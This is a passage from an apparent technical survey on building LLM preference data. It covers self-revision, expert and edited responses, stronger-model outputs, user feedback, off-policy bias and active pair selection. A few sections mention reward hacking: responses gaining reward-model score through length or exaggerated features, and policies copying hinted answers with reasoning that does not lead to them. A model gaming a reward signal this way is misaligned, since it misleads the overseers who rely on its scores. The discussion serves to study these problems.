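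Ye and Ng also used the method to train Llama-2-13B over three rounds, this time stating a preference for detailed and in-depth responses in the prompt. They stored the preference with each response because they wanted the policy to follow stated preferences. The table shows how often the trained policy beat each reference model on 200 prompts. All three policies received the preference at test time.

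| Source of training responses | Against ChatGPT | Against GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random samples, no stated preference | 59.1% | 30.8% |
| Random samples with the preference in the prompt | 64.3% | 39.2% |
| The same, with revisions | 72.4% | 43.2% |

Stating the preference before the answer accounted for about two-thirds of the gain against GPT-4 and two-fifths of the gain against ChatGPT. It adds a few tokens to each prompt, so a team can try it before paying for revisions.

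All of these policies date from 2024 or earlier. Ye and Ng didn't test reasoning tasks, where they expected a model to have more trouble improving its own work.

### When revision spoils a good response

Let p be the success rate of first drafts, f the chance that a revision fixes a bad draft and s the chance that it spoils a good one. If the policy revises every draft once, the new success rate is

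p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f

If revision fixes a fraction f of bad responses and spoils a fraction s of good ones, it raises the success rate only when the initial rate is below f / (f + s). With f = 10% and s = 5%, revision raises a success rate of 1% to about 11%, leaves one of 67% unchanged and lowers one of 90% to 86.5%. Bai and colleagues started from replies that were mostly harmful, so they had many to fix and few to spoil. GPT-4 started with 93% of its maths answers correct, so few needed fixing.

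If a program or reward model can reliably identify failures, the team can revise only those and avoid spoiling good drafts. Revising a failed draft is more likely to succeed than drawing a new sample if f is higher than p. This favours revision on hard prompts, where p is low, unless f is also close to zero.

When follow-up prompts add no outside information, results depend heavily on how the prompts are worded and ordered. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested several methods on DeepSeek-V3. Self-Refine changed the model's scores on six benchmarks by between −0.6 and +19.8 points. A version of Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its attempt before trying again, lowered all six scores by 1.9 to 25.2 points.

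Outside information doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In the same tests, RARR, which revises answers against retrieved evidence, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 24.8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. CRITIC, which bases its critiques on feedback from tools, lowered the model's score on GSM8K by 12.4 points.

Models often overlook errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this a blind spot and found it in most of the models it tested. Adding a short correction marker to the model's output reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. The models could evidently correct the errors, but their own text didn't trigger the correction. The study links the blind spot to training data, since a typical response in common fine-tuning datasets contains no correction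 markers. Presenting a draft as another writer's work might therefore produce a better critique.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports more optimistic results. The researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning, and every model recovered some of the time. Success rates fell by 78.1% on average for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and by 41.7% for larger ones. Li (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, which seems to conflict with the smaller drop for larger models.

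Both results can be true. Inserted errors can be similarly difficult for every model, but a strong model's own errors are mostly on harder problems because it gets the easier ones right. Li's measure is more relevant to a team collecting preference data, because the drafts that need revision are the policy's own failures. A better policy may produce fewer bad drafts, but each may be harder to fix.

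### Longer responses and higher scores

Revision can also raise a response's score without making it more useful. When Scheurer and colleagues tested ways to choose among five revisions, picking the longest beat a random choice in 65% of comparisons, while their model-based method did so in 56%. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so the readers may have been right to prefer it. But a reward model trained on such judgements could learn to favour length itself, and follow-up prompts for more detail would then raise scores simply by making responses longer.

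Length may explain part of Ye and Ng's training results. They chose the preference for detailed and in-depth responses partly because their reward model already favoured them, and the version of AlpacaEval they used for these tests didn't adjust for length. In a separate test, when prompted for thorough answers, the policy trained with revisions averaged 508 tokens, compared with 461 for the policy trained without revisions and 379 for the policy trained on ordinary random samples. When prompted for concise answers, the policy trained with revisions still averaged 199 tokens, compared with 176 for the policy trained on ordinary samples.

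Repeated revision also selects for the reward model's errors more than once. If the first winner has a feature that the reward model scores too highly, such as a confident opening, its revisions may keep that feature, and the second selection then favours revisions that exaggerate it. Ye and Ng acknowledge that their method may be vulnerable to this kind of reward hacking. Using a different reward model for the final selection would reduce the risk if the two models make different errors.

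### When the feedback is exact

A poor revision may come from bad feedback or from a failure to act on good feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ruled out bad feedback by testing 19 models on writing tasks that a program can check, such as hitting an exact word count or placing given words in given positions. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them all.

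| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.6% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

Exact feedback is nearly enough for the strongest current models on these tasks. Smaller open models, which teams often train, vary far more. Size alone doesn't explain the variation, since Llama 3.1 8B did much better than Qwen3 32B on exact length.

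When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B both revised Qwen's drafts, Llama met the length target in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%, so better first drafts don't explain the difference. A team can therefore test several revisers on the same drafts before choosing one, although revising with a different model makes the data less on-policy.

Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft word for word, and models that had done this were much less likely to succeed later. Removing the earlier conversation from the prompt changed how often they stopped repeating themselves, but it didn't reliably increase final success. On tasks with required words, which resemble the goldfish rule, most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. A program can easily detect an exact repeat, which is a sensible point to abandon the draft and sample a new one.

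These tests measure whether a draft follows the rules, not how well it is written. A model can meet a word count by adding empty phrases, so a team still needs a reward model or a reader to compare the drafts that pass.

### Hints when every sample fails

A hint can get reinforcement learning started on prompts whose sampled answers all fail. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of success without the hint and 10% with it, the chance of at least one success among eight answers rises from 0.8% to 57%. The team can then remove the hint from the prompt and train the policy on the successful answers.

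Bai and colleagues fine-tuned on revised responses partly so that the policy would write acceptable replies before reinforcement learning began and therefore need less exploration. The easier problem formats in *Cog-DRIFT* served a similar purpose.

Removing the hint makes the data off-policy. In the example above, a particular successful answer might be 100 times as likely with the hint as without it. Standard reinforcement learning would correct for this by giving the answer a weight of 1/100, so the policy would learn from it steadily but very slowly. Without the correction, the policy learns faster, but the training is closer to imitation. The hint also has to leave part of the problem for the policy to solve. If it gives away the final answer, the policy can copy that answer and attach reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

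### Prompting for a better and a worse response

A team can use prompts to produce both responses in a preference pair. Xu and colleagues asked the policy for a top-notch response that deserved 10 out of 10, and then for one that deserved 3. They paired both responses with the original request, labelled the first as chosen, and trained on the pairs with a variant of DPO. Each pair required two generations, and the responses did not have to be judged.

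They chose this approach because small models are poor judges. When Mistral-7B gave about 60,000 responses a score out of 5, roughly 80% got a 4, which left little basis for ranking them. The table compares the two approaches by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing preference data only | 21.5% | 30.4% |
| Pairs the model judged itself, third round | 19.7% | 27.0% |
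| Prompted pairs, first round | 23.4% | 32.5% |
| Prompted pairs, third round | 25.9% | 34.5% |

The researchers raised the score they requested for rejected responses from 3 to 5 in the second round and again in the third, to 9 according to their text but 7 according to their tables. This narrowed the quality gap as the policy improved. When they kept the score at 3 throughout, Mistral-7B finished at 23.7% instead of 25.9%. Scores on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, hardly changed in either case.

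Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that the chosen responses will be better. In its simplest form, it assumes that asking for a score r changes the policy to

π(y | x, r) ∝ exp(−γ(q(x, y) − r)²) × π₀(y | x)

where q(x, y) is the true quality of response y and γ sets how closely quality follows the request. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write poems of quality 9, 6 and 3, and γ is 0.1. A request for a 10 produces the best poem 81% of the time, and a request for a 3 produces the worst one 70% of the time.

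But the formula assumes what needs to be shown, that the model's standard for a 10 matches true quality. Better evidence comes from a separate reward model, which on average scored responses higher when the prompt had requested a higher score. Even so, in many pairs the response prompted for the higher score could still be the worse one. The formula also only reweights responses the policy could already write, so a response with zero probability stays at zero.

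Training on the pairs worked better than leaving the request for a 10 in the prompt. When the prompt included that request at test time, without further training, Mistral-7B's win rate rose only from 21.5% to 22.5%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 6.0 to 5.5. The researchers attribute the poor result to the leaked phrases about scores, which they had filtered out of the training data.

A draft and its revision could also serve as a preference pair, with the revision labelled as chosen. Scheurer and colleagues' comparisons suggest how reliable that label might be: readers preferred the revision 59% of the time when it was made without feedback, and 69% of the time when it was made with human feedback and selection. Geng and colleagues' labels based on model size agreed with GPT-4o more often than either rate. A program can confirm that the revision fixed the problem for the goldfish rule,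 but someone still has to compare the two versions for tone or helpfulness.

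## When should a person or a stronger model supply the response?

Sampling and follow-up prompts work only if the policy can sometimes write a good response. When it can't, a team can pay a person to write one or to fix the policy's best attempt, generate one with a stronger model, or use a correction that a user has already made. These responses may be much better than the policy's own, but they also differ in ways unrelated to quality, and the policy can learn those differences too during preference training.

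### Writing a response from scratch

Expert writing is most useful where existing models keep failing. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset meant to align models with a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts, who all held doctorates or were working towards them, spent about a year on it. They put each question to three models and rated every answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable, and then supplied a better answer.

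The experts revised a model's answer when it was a useful starting point. When it had basic errors or the wrong line of reasoning, they usually started again. Of the 2,782 responses collected for SFT, 543 were model answers that the experts accepted unchanged. They wrote or edited the rest, about 320 per expert for the year. The project paid per sample, at an unpublished rate.

The preference pairs took little extra work because the experts had already rated the models' answers. Pairing each accepted response with the unacceptable ones gave 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts. An expert had written the chosen response in 91% of the pairs.

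To test the data, the researchers added it to the training mix for a four-billion-parameter Gemma model. The three team leaders then compared models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Comparison | First model preferred | Second model preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert SFT data vs. no expert data | 51.3% | 14.4% |
| Expert SFT data and pairs vs. no expert data | 45.8% | 12.7% |
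| Expert SFT data and pairs vs. expert SFT data only | 28.0% | 20.9% |

The remaining judgements were ties or cases where both answers failed. The expert responses had a clear effect, although they made up only about 0.1% of the SFT examples. The effect of the pairs, which made up nearly 3% of the preference data, wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.166). This may be because the model had already learned to imitate most of the chosen responses. The test could also have missed a real improvement, since the judges' agreement on the last comparison was barely better than chance.

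The larger result is harder to interpret because longer answers were more likely to win, and the model trained on expert responses averaged 340 words per answer, compared with 152 for the model trained without them. Sencar and colleagues point out that answers under the framework should include context and competing scholarly views, so some of the extra length was intended.

The gains also varied by team. One team wrote or edited 99.8% of its responses, and the model trained on expert responses won 80.0% of judgements on that team leader's test questions. Another team took nearly half of its responses unchanged from models, and the model trained on expert responses won only 33.3% on its leader's questions. The experts' own writing may have added something the models lacked, but the teams also covered different topics, which could explain the difference.

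### Editing the model's best attempt

Editing a response costs less than writing one when most of the response is already sound. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta added an editing step to its preference collection. Annotators compared two responses from different models and rated how much better one was. They could then improve the preferred response by editing it themselves or by asking the model to revise it based on their feedback. Some prompts therefore have three ranked responses: edited, chosen and rejected.

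An annotator who has just compared two goldfish poems has already read both, so correcting one opening word takes little more time. The edited poem and the two originals yield up to three preference pairs. The pair of the edited poem and its original is especially precise because the two share an author and almost every word. In the DPO loss, the terms for the tokens before the first edit cancel exactly, leaving only the correction and its effect on the probability of the rest of the poem.

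Meta trained only on pairs that annotators rated "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those with similar responses. A team that applied this filter to its edits would lose many small corrections.

NVIDIA collected edits on a larger scale. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators through two vendors. Three to five people wrote comments of 50 to 250 words on each response, and a separate group edited responses using the three comments most consistent with one another. The final dataset has comments on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461 responses.

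The researchers didn't send a response for editing if most annotators had rated it perfectly helpful, since there was nothing to improve, or not helpful at all, since it needed a complete rewrite. Sencar and colleagues' experts made a similar distinction between revising a response and starting again.

The comments were a large part of the work. They averaged 438 characters, so three came to about 1,300 characters, compared with 1,643 for the average response sent for editing. A team that only wants better responses could save much of this effort by having one person read and edit each response, as Meta did. NVIDIA also wanted to train models to write comments and make edits.

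Editors need supervision too. Early in the project, many ignored the comments and made whatever changes they saw fit. These bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits of the same responses lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors had an incentive to cut text because deleting is easier than writing. The researchers had the tasks redone, then used the good and bad edits as preference pairs.

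These pairs helped stop the editing model from returning responses unchanged. When trained only to imitate human edits, the model left about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. Human editors keep most of the original words, so a model can imitate them fairly well by copying. Reinforcement learning ended this copying by using a reward model trained to prefer good edits over both bad edits and unchanged responses.

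The trained models raised the Arena-Hard score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 62.4 to 74.8 and that of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a stronger model, from 85.0 to 87.0. When Nemotron commented on and edited its own responses without this training, it scored 84.6. The differences for Nemotron are close to the margin of error, but they suggest that human edits can help on hard prompts where follow-up prompting alone doesn't.

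### Using a stronger model

A stronger model can answer thousands of prompts without anyone having to pay writers. Wang and colleagues used Nemotron with their comment and editing models to answer about 22,000 prompts. For each prompt, the system wrote eight drafts, revised them using many comments and kept the version that a reward model scored highest. This took about 16 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on the results.

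| Model trained | Arena-Hard, before → after | Average length in characters, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.3 → 55.5 | 1,320 → 3,380 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.4 → 88.8 | 1,828 → 2,838 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 85.0 → 88.4 | 2,200 → 2,508 |

The weakest model gained the most. Its responses also became more than twice as long, which probably helped its score. But length can't explain the whole gain, because the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.9% to 41.5%.

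A team may not be allowed to train on responses from the strongest model it can use. Wang and colleagues excluded ChatGPT's responses from their data and chose models whose licences permit commercial use. They needed a separate agreement for two Mistral models.

Outside models can also write both responses in a pair. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA used responses from 17 models and had three to five people compare each pair. Annotators could mark "Neither response is valid", and NVIDIA removed any pair that even one annotator marked this way. A team could instead send those prompts to a human writer, since it has no reliably good response to them.

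### Turning users' corrections into pairs

Users often say what is wrong with a response without being paid to. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of messages repeated or refined an earlier request and gave some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

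Someone usually has to write a better response to turn a complaint into a preference pair, because few conversations contain one that visibly satisfied the user. *DRIFT* (2025) used WildFeedback, a dataset of real conversations with 10,467 labelled as dissatisfied and 4,378 as satisfied. Only 491 items, or 0.55% of the data, show a user going from dissatisfied to satisfied after the model revised its answer.

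Jin and colleagues had the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write the better response itself. The policy rewrote its earlier answer after seeing the user's follow-up message. The rewrite became the chosen response, and the earlier answer became the rejected one. For comparison, they also had the policy write new answers without seeing the earlier answer or the follow-up message. In a third method, the policy wrote 64 responses per prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst.

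| Training | Users' test | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Best and worst of 64 | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |

In the users' test, an AI judge used a user's past conversations to predict whether that user would prefer the model's answer to ChatGPT's original one. Feedback added 5.7 points on this test but hardly anything on the two general benchmarks. Most of the gain came from generating another answer and filtering the results, much as Scheurer and colleagues found with summaries. Sampling 64 responses worked far better on the general benchmarks, although that method also used different prompts and kept generating new pairs during training. Users' messages seem most valuable for learning what particular users want.

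Most of the gains depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. The reported gains were 23.4 points on the users' test and 17.7 on the general benchmarks, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without these filters. A rewrite that follows a user's feedback can be worse than the original because some users give harmful instructions or contradict their earlier requests. Using the free feedback therefore still requires a classifier, a rewrite and a reliable reward model.

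Variety among users also mattered. Training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from only ten.

These results are harder to interpret because the researchers replaced ChatGPT's side of each conversation with Llama's responses, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. The users had therefore been complaining about ChatGPT's answers, not the Llama responses that replaced them. A company that trains on conversations with its own model wouldn't have this mismatch.

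Feedback can help even when it doesn't include the correct answer. In a separate experiment, simulated users told the model only which step of a maths solution looked wrong. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The hints came from an existing dataset in which people had marked the errors, so the feedback still required human annotation.

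### Why outside responses can teach the wrong thing

A response from outside is usually much less probable under the policy than one of its own. Suppose the policy gives each token of its own responses a typical probability of 50%, and each token of a person's response 30%. Over 200 tokens, the difference multiplies:

(0.5 / 0.3)^200 ≈ 10^44

The policy is about 10^44 times less likely to produce the person's response than its own. If the person instead edits ten tokens of the policy's response, and the other 190 stay as likely as before, the edited version is only about 165 times less likely than the original.

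DPO can still raise the probability of the person's response, because its loss depends only on how much the probabilities of responses have changed from those under the reference policy. But a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so training on a person's response teaches the policy to continue that person's sentences, while in use it has to continue its own. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

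A second problem arises when the chosen and rejected responses always have different authors. Suppose a person writes every chosen goldfish poem and the policy writes every rejected one. The person gives 40% of the poems a title, and the policy gives 60% a title. Nobody asked for fewer titles, but the DPO formula from Pan and colleagues treats the difference as a preference. With β = 0.1, the weights are

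with a title: (0.4 / 0.6)^10 × 0.6 ≈ 0.010

without a title: (0.6 / 0.4)^10 × 0.4 ≈ 23.1

In the formula's limit, the policy would title only about 0.05% of its poems, and real training also pushes that share down. A reward model can make the same mistake by learning to recognise the human author instead of judging the poem.

A team can reduce this risk by making it hard to predict the label from who wrote the response. Meta's annotators compared responses from two models, either of which could win. Edits and user-guided rewrites keep most of the policy's wording or at least its style. In one method tested in *DRIFT*, the policy writes both responses. The prompt for the chosen response includes the user's complaint and an instruction to improve, while the prompt for the rejected one includes only the conversation before the complaint.

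### How much on-policy data helps

Adding a few of the policy's own responses to an outside dataset can help a lot if the dataset's chosen responses are already good. Pan and colleagues took 10% or 20% of the prompts in their UltraFeedback datasets and drew eight responses to each from the policy. They then added the highest-scoring response to the existing pair for that prompt.

| Chosen responses | Prompts with on-policy data | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
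| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

About 33,000 samples raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points when the chosen responses were good. Doubling the share brought no further gain, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by about two points. The gain was only 1.9 points when the chosen responses were poor, and that may be too high. It is measured from a starting score of 25.8, which matches an earlier run with low-tier chosen responses. But the average quality listed for this dataset matches the medium tier, which scored 26.7, and the gain from that score is 1.0 points.

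The cause of the larger gain is also unclear. The main text describes the new samples as rejected responses. But in the appendix, a new sample that scores higher than the existing chosen response replaces it, and the old chosen response becomes the rejected one. If the experiments followed the appendix, some of the gain could come from better chosen responses rather than from on-policy data.

Other evidence is mixed. Lambert cites Malik and colleagues (2025) as showing that on-policy data is particularly important for RLHF, compared with public datasets that pool responses from many models. But Pan and colleagues warn that relying on it too heavily can make training unstable. Off-policy pairs can also work well. Geng and colleagues improved a Llama-based policy with pairs written entirely by two Qwen models, and the Olmo team did something similar.

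In both cases, the two responses came from models in the same family, which probably share many habits of style. The quality gap would then be easier to see than the gap between an expert's essay and a small model's answer. This could explain why some off-policy pairs work so well, but nobody has tested it directly by varying who or what wrote the responses while holding quality constant.

SFT avoids part of the problem because it doesn't use rejected responses. Lambert notes that human-written examples for SFT don't need to be on-policy. A team can therefore buy outside responses for the prompts on which its policy fails, fine-tune on them, and then sample the improved policy to make preference pairs. Clay and colleagues similarly fine-tuned their models on a film quote before reinforcement learning.

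## Which pairs of responses are worth labelling?

When a team collects responses from sampling, revision, human writers and stronger models, it soon has more pairs than it can afford to label. Thirty goldfish poems make 435 pairs, and a model would learn almost nothing from many of those labels. In active learning, the team estimates each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, labels the pair it expects the model to learn the most from, and updates its estimates before choosing another. Researchers disagree about which pairs are the most informative to label.

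### One prompt, four poems

Suppose a reward model gives four poems these invented estimates:

| Poem | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 to 1.7 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.8 | −1.8 to −0.2 |

More labels would reduce the part of a reward model's uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. A common way to measure this part is to train several small reward models on the same labels and take the standard deviation of their scores.

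The Bradley-Terry formula turns these ranges into a range of win rates. In the best case for C, its reward is 1.7 and D's is −1.8, so C beats D with probability σ(3.5), or 97%. In the worst case, the rewards are −0.7 and −0.2, and the probability is σ(−0.5), or 38%.

| Method | Pair | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | Any of the six | Ignores the estimates |
| Highest uncertainty (InfoMax) | C and D | Widest range of win rates, from 38% to 97% |
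| Two likely winners (double Thompson sampling) | A and B | Only these two could be the best poem |
| Largest optimistic gap (DeltaUCB) | A and D | Highest best-case win rate, at 98.4% |

Double Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each poem from its range and picks the poem with the highest draw, which is A 74% of the time and B otherwise. It then draws again until a different poem has the highest draw, and that poem completes the pair. The method comes from research on duelling bandits, in which a gambler plays two slot machines at a time and learns only which one paid more. A gambler with a good strategy soon plays only the best machines.

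DeltaUCB selects a pair in which one response might be much better than the other. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) is also designed to find such a pair, but its choice is partly random. It picks the poem with the highest draw and then, from new draws, the poem with the lowest. Here it would pick A and D 72% of the time and B and D 25% of the time.

### A test with 30 models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of selecting pairs on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Thirty open models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answered every prompt. Twenty small networks on top of an existing reward model supplied the estimates and were updated after every 64 prompts. An AI judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored the two selected responses from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring one became the chosen response.

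The researchers then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset with DPO. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. In the table, the policy gain is the average improvement on GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

| Selection method | Responses judged per prompt | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
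| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Random choice | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four, and a random other | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
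| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |

Between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better policy than 60,000 pairs selected at random or by the standard bandit methods. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on a full dataset built without active selection.

DeltaQwen needs no labelling because, like the Olmo 3 recipe, it always marks Qwen3-32B's response as preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's. It gave the largest policy gain but by far the weakest reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the weak reward model to the lack of variety in the data. A reward model could predict every label by recognising the larger model's style, but that is little help in ranking responses from other models.

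AlpacaEval 2 accounts for DeltaQwen's lead over DRTS. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS gained 0.083 on average, DeltaQwen 0.077 and random choice 0.036.

### Why two excellent responses make a poor pair

Double Thompson sampling worked as designed. Its chosen responses were among the best in the table, and its rejected responses were nearly as good. Bandit methods try to minimise regret, the reward lost by choosing anything except the best option. That suits a gambler who pays for every bad play, or a company that shows both responses to customers. But a team building a dataset loses nothing by including a terrible rejected response, and DPO can learn only from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses.

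A different problem with InfoMax was that it kept selecting small older models. These models usually fail but occasionally write a good response, so the estimates for them are uncertain, while large recent models score well so consistently that their estimates are nearly certain. As a result, InfoMax's chosen responses averaged only 3.67. Such comparisons did little to improve the policy but were more useful for training the reward model, which has to rank weak responses as well as strong ones.

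The table also bears on the debate about chosen quality. DRTS and the best-of-four rule had nearly identical chosen scores, but DRTS's rejected responses scored 1.8 points lower and its policy gain was more than three times as large. Pan and colleagues had found little benefit from widening the gap alone, and Geng and colleagues' gains had levelled off at about 0.55 points, but here the gain was larger at a gap of 2.8 than at 0.9.

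These studies used different judges, so their scores may not be on the same scale. DRTS also takes many of its rejected responses from the weakest models, so the policy may have learned to avoid traits particular to those models' responses. That effect can't be separated from the effect of the gap using the average scores.

### How far the advantage holds

The gains in the table come from single runs. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random choice. On three other sets of prompts, both methods also produced policy gains at least twice that of random choice.

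The evidence that DRTS and DeltaUCB produce better reward models is weaker. Over five seeds, their average gains were 0.277 and 0.282 respectively, about the same as the 0.278 from one run with random pairs. The repeated runs may have used settings tuned for DPO, which could have lowered their scores.

The training method also affects how much selection helps. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with two alternatives to DPO, called IPO and SimPO.

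| Selection method | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| Random choice | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |

With SimPO, DRTS's lead over random choice shrank to 0.015, about one standard deviation between seeds. Random pairs with SimPO beat every set of selected pairs with DPO. A team that already has a large random dataset might therefore gain more from changing the training method than from collecting new pairs. DRTS still reached its best results with far fewer pairs than random choice did under all three training methods.

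Selection works only if the pool contains suitable pairs. When the researchers limited DRTS to the 15 largest models, its policy gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017, because the pool no longer had enough weak responses to reject. The gain was 0.073 with the 15 smallest models and 0.090 with a mix of the five largest and five smallest.

Candidates may vary equally little when the policy writes them all itself. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies this setting, using a method that selects first by the policy's uncertainty and then by the difference in reward. Random choice was hard to beat at equal labelling budgets.

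The method needs fewer labels but more responses. With 30 models, 10,000 selected pairs require 300,000 responses, while 60,000 random pairs require only 120,000. Selection is cheaper overall if one label costs more than generating about 3.6 responses. Human labels easily cost that much, but the AI judge's labels may not. In this experiment, judging all the responses took about as many GPU hours as generating them, so labelling a pair took about as much compute as generating two responses. At that rate, selection saves compute with 5,000 pairs but not with 10,000.

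Nobody has shown that the savings carry over to human labels, since the AI judge supplied all the labels. The uncertainty estimates also relied on a strong reward model that others had already trained. A team in a specialised field may not have one, so its first estimates could be much worse.

### The case for near-ties

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends almost the opposite of DeltaUCB. It treats pairs with nearly equal rewards as the most informative, because their outcomes are the hardest to predict. A result from Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, shows what this argument includes and what it leaves out. For a reward model with one adjustable parameter, the information in a label is

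P(1 − P) × g²

where P is the probability that one response beats the other, and g is the difference between the two responses in how strongly their rewards depend on the parameter.

The first factor is largest for near-ties. For poems A and B, P is 55% and P(1 − P) is 0.248. For A and D, P is 95% and the factor is 0.045, about 5.5 times smaller. But the second factor is often larger for very different responses. If g is more than 2.3 times as large for A and D as for A and B, the label on A and D carries more information. A label on two poems that differ by a single word may teach the model almost nothing, even if the poems are nearly tied.

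Double Thompson sampling compares only the best responses with one another, so its poor results don't refute the case for near-ties. A reward model might learn more from near-ties at every level of quality. The formula also measures how precisely labels determine the reward, not how much a few thousand DPO pairs improve a policy.

### Sampling more useful pairs

Feng and colleagues change how the policy writes a pair, so they don't need a large pool to select from. Half of their pairs are ordinary samples from the policy π. In the other half, one response comes from π⁺, which exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from π⁻, which partly reverses it:

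π⁺(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) × [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]^β

π⁻(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) × [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]^β

In practice, the method applies these formulas to one token at a time. Suppose the reference policy starts a sentence with "Gliding" 20% of the time and with "In" 80% of the time, and training has raised "Gliding" to 60%. With β = 0.1, π⁺ starts with "Gliding" 64% of the time and π⁻ does so 56% of the time. The shift is small for one token but adds up over a response. In the first round, the policy and the reference are identical, so the method is the same as ordinary sampling.

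This sampling corrects for an effect of the sigmoid function. An error of one point in the policy's implied reward should ideally count equally wherever it occurs, but DPO measures errors in probability. If the policy implies a reward difference of 0 and the true difference is 1, the probability is wrong by 23 percentage points. If the policy implies 3 and the truth is 4, the probability is wrong by only 3 percentage points, so DPO gives this error almost no weight. Compared with ordinary sampling, Feng and colleagues' method raises the frequency of pairs with an implied difference of 3 about 5.5 times as much as that of pairs with no difference. The two errors then count as 0.92 and 0.65, which is much closer to equal.

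Feng and colleagues prove that, with this sampling, the DPO update points in the direction that raises true reward fastest, minus the KL penalty, apart from an error term. They describe their method as optimal, but the proof has several conditions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and all rewards lie between −R and R.
- The error term grows with the square of the policy's mistakes about reward, so it is small only when the policy is already nearly right. Its upper limit also contains e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when R is 5.
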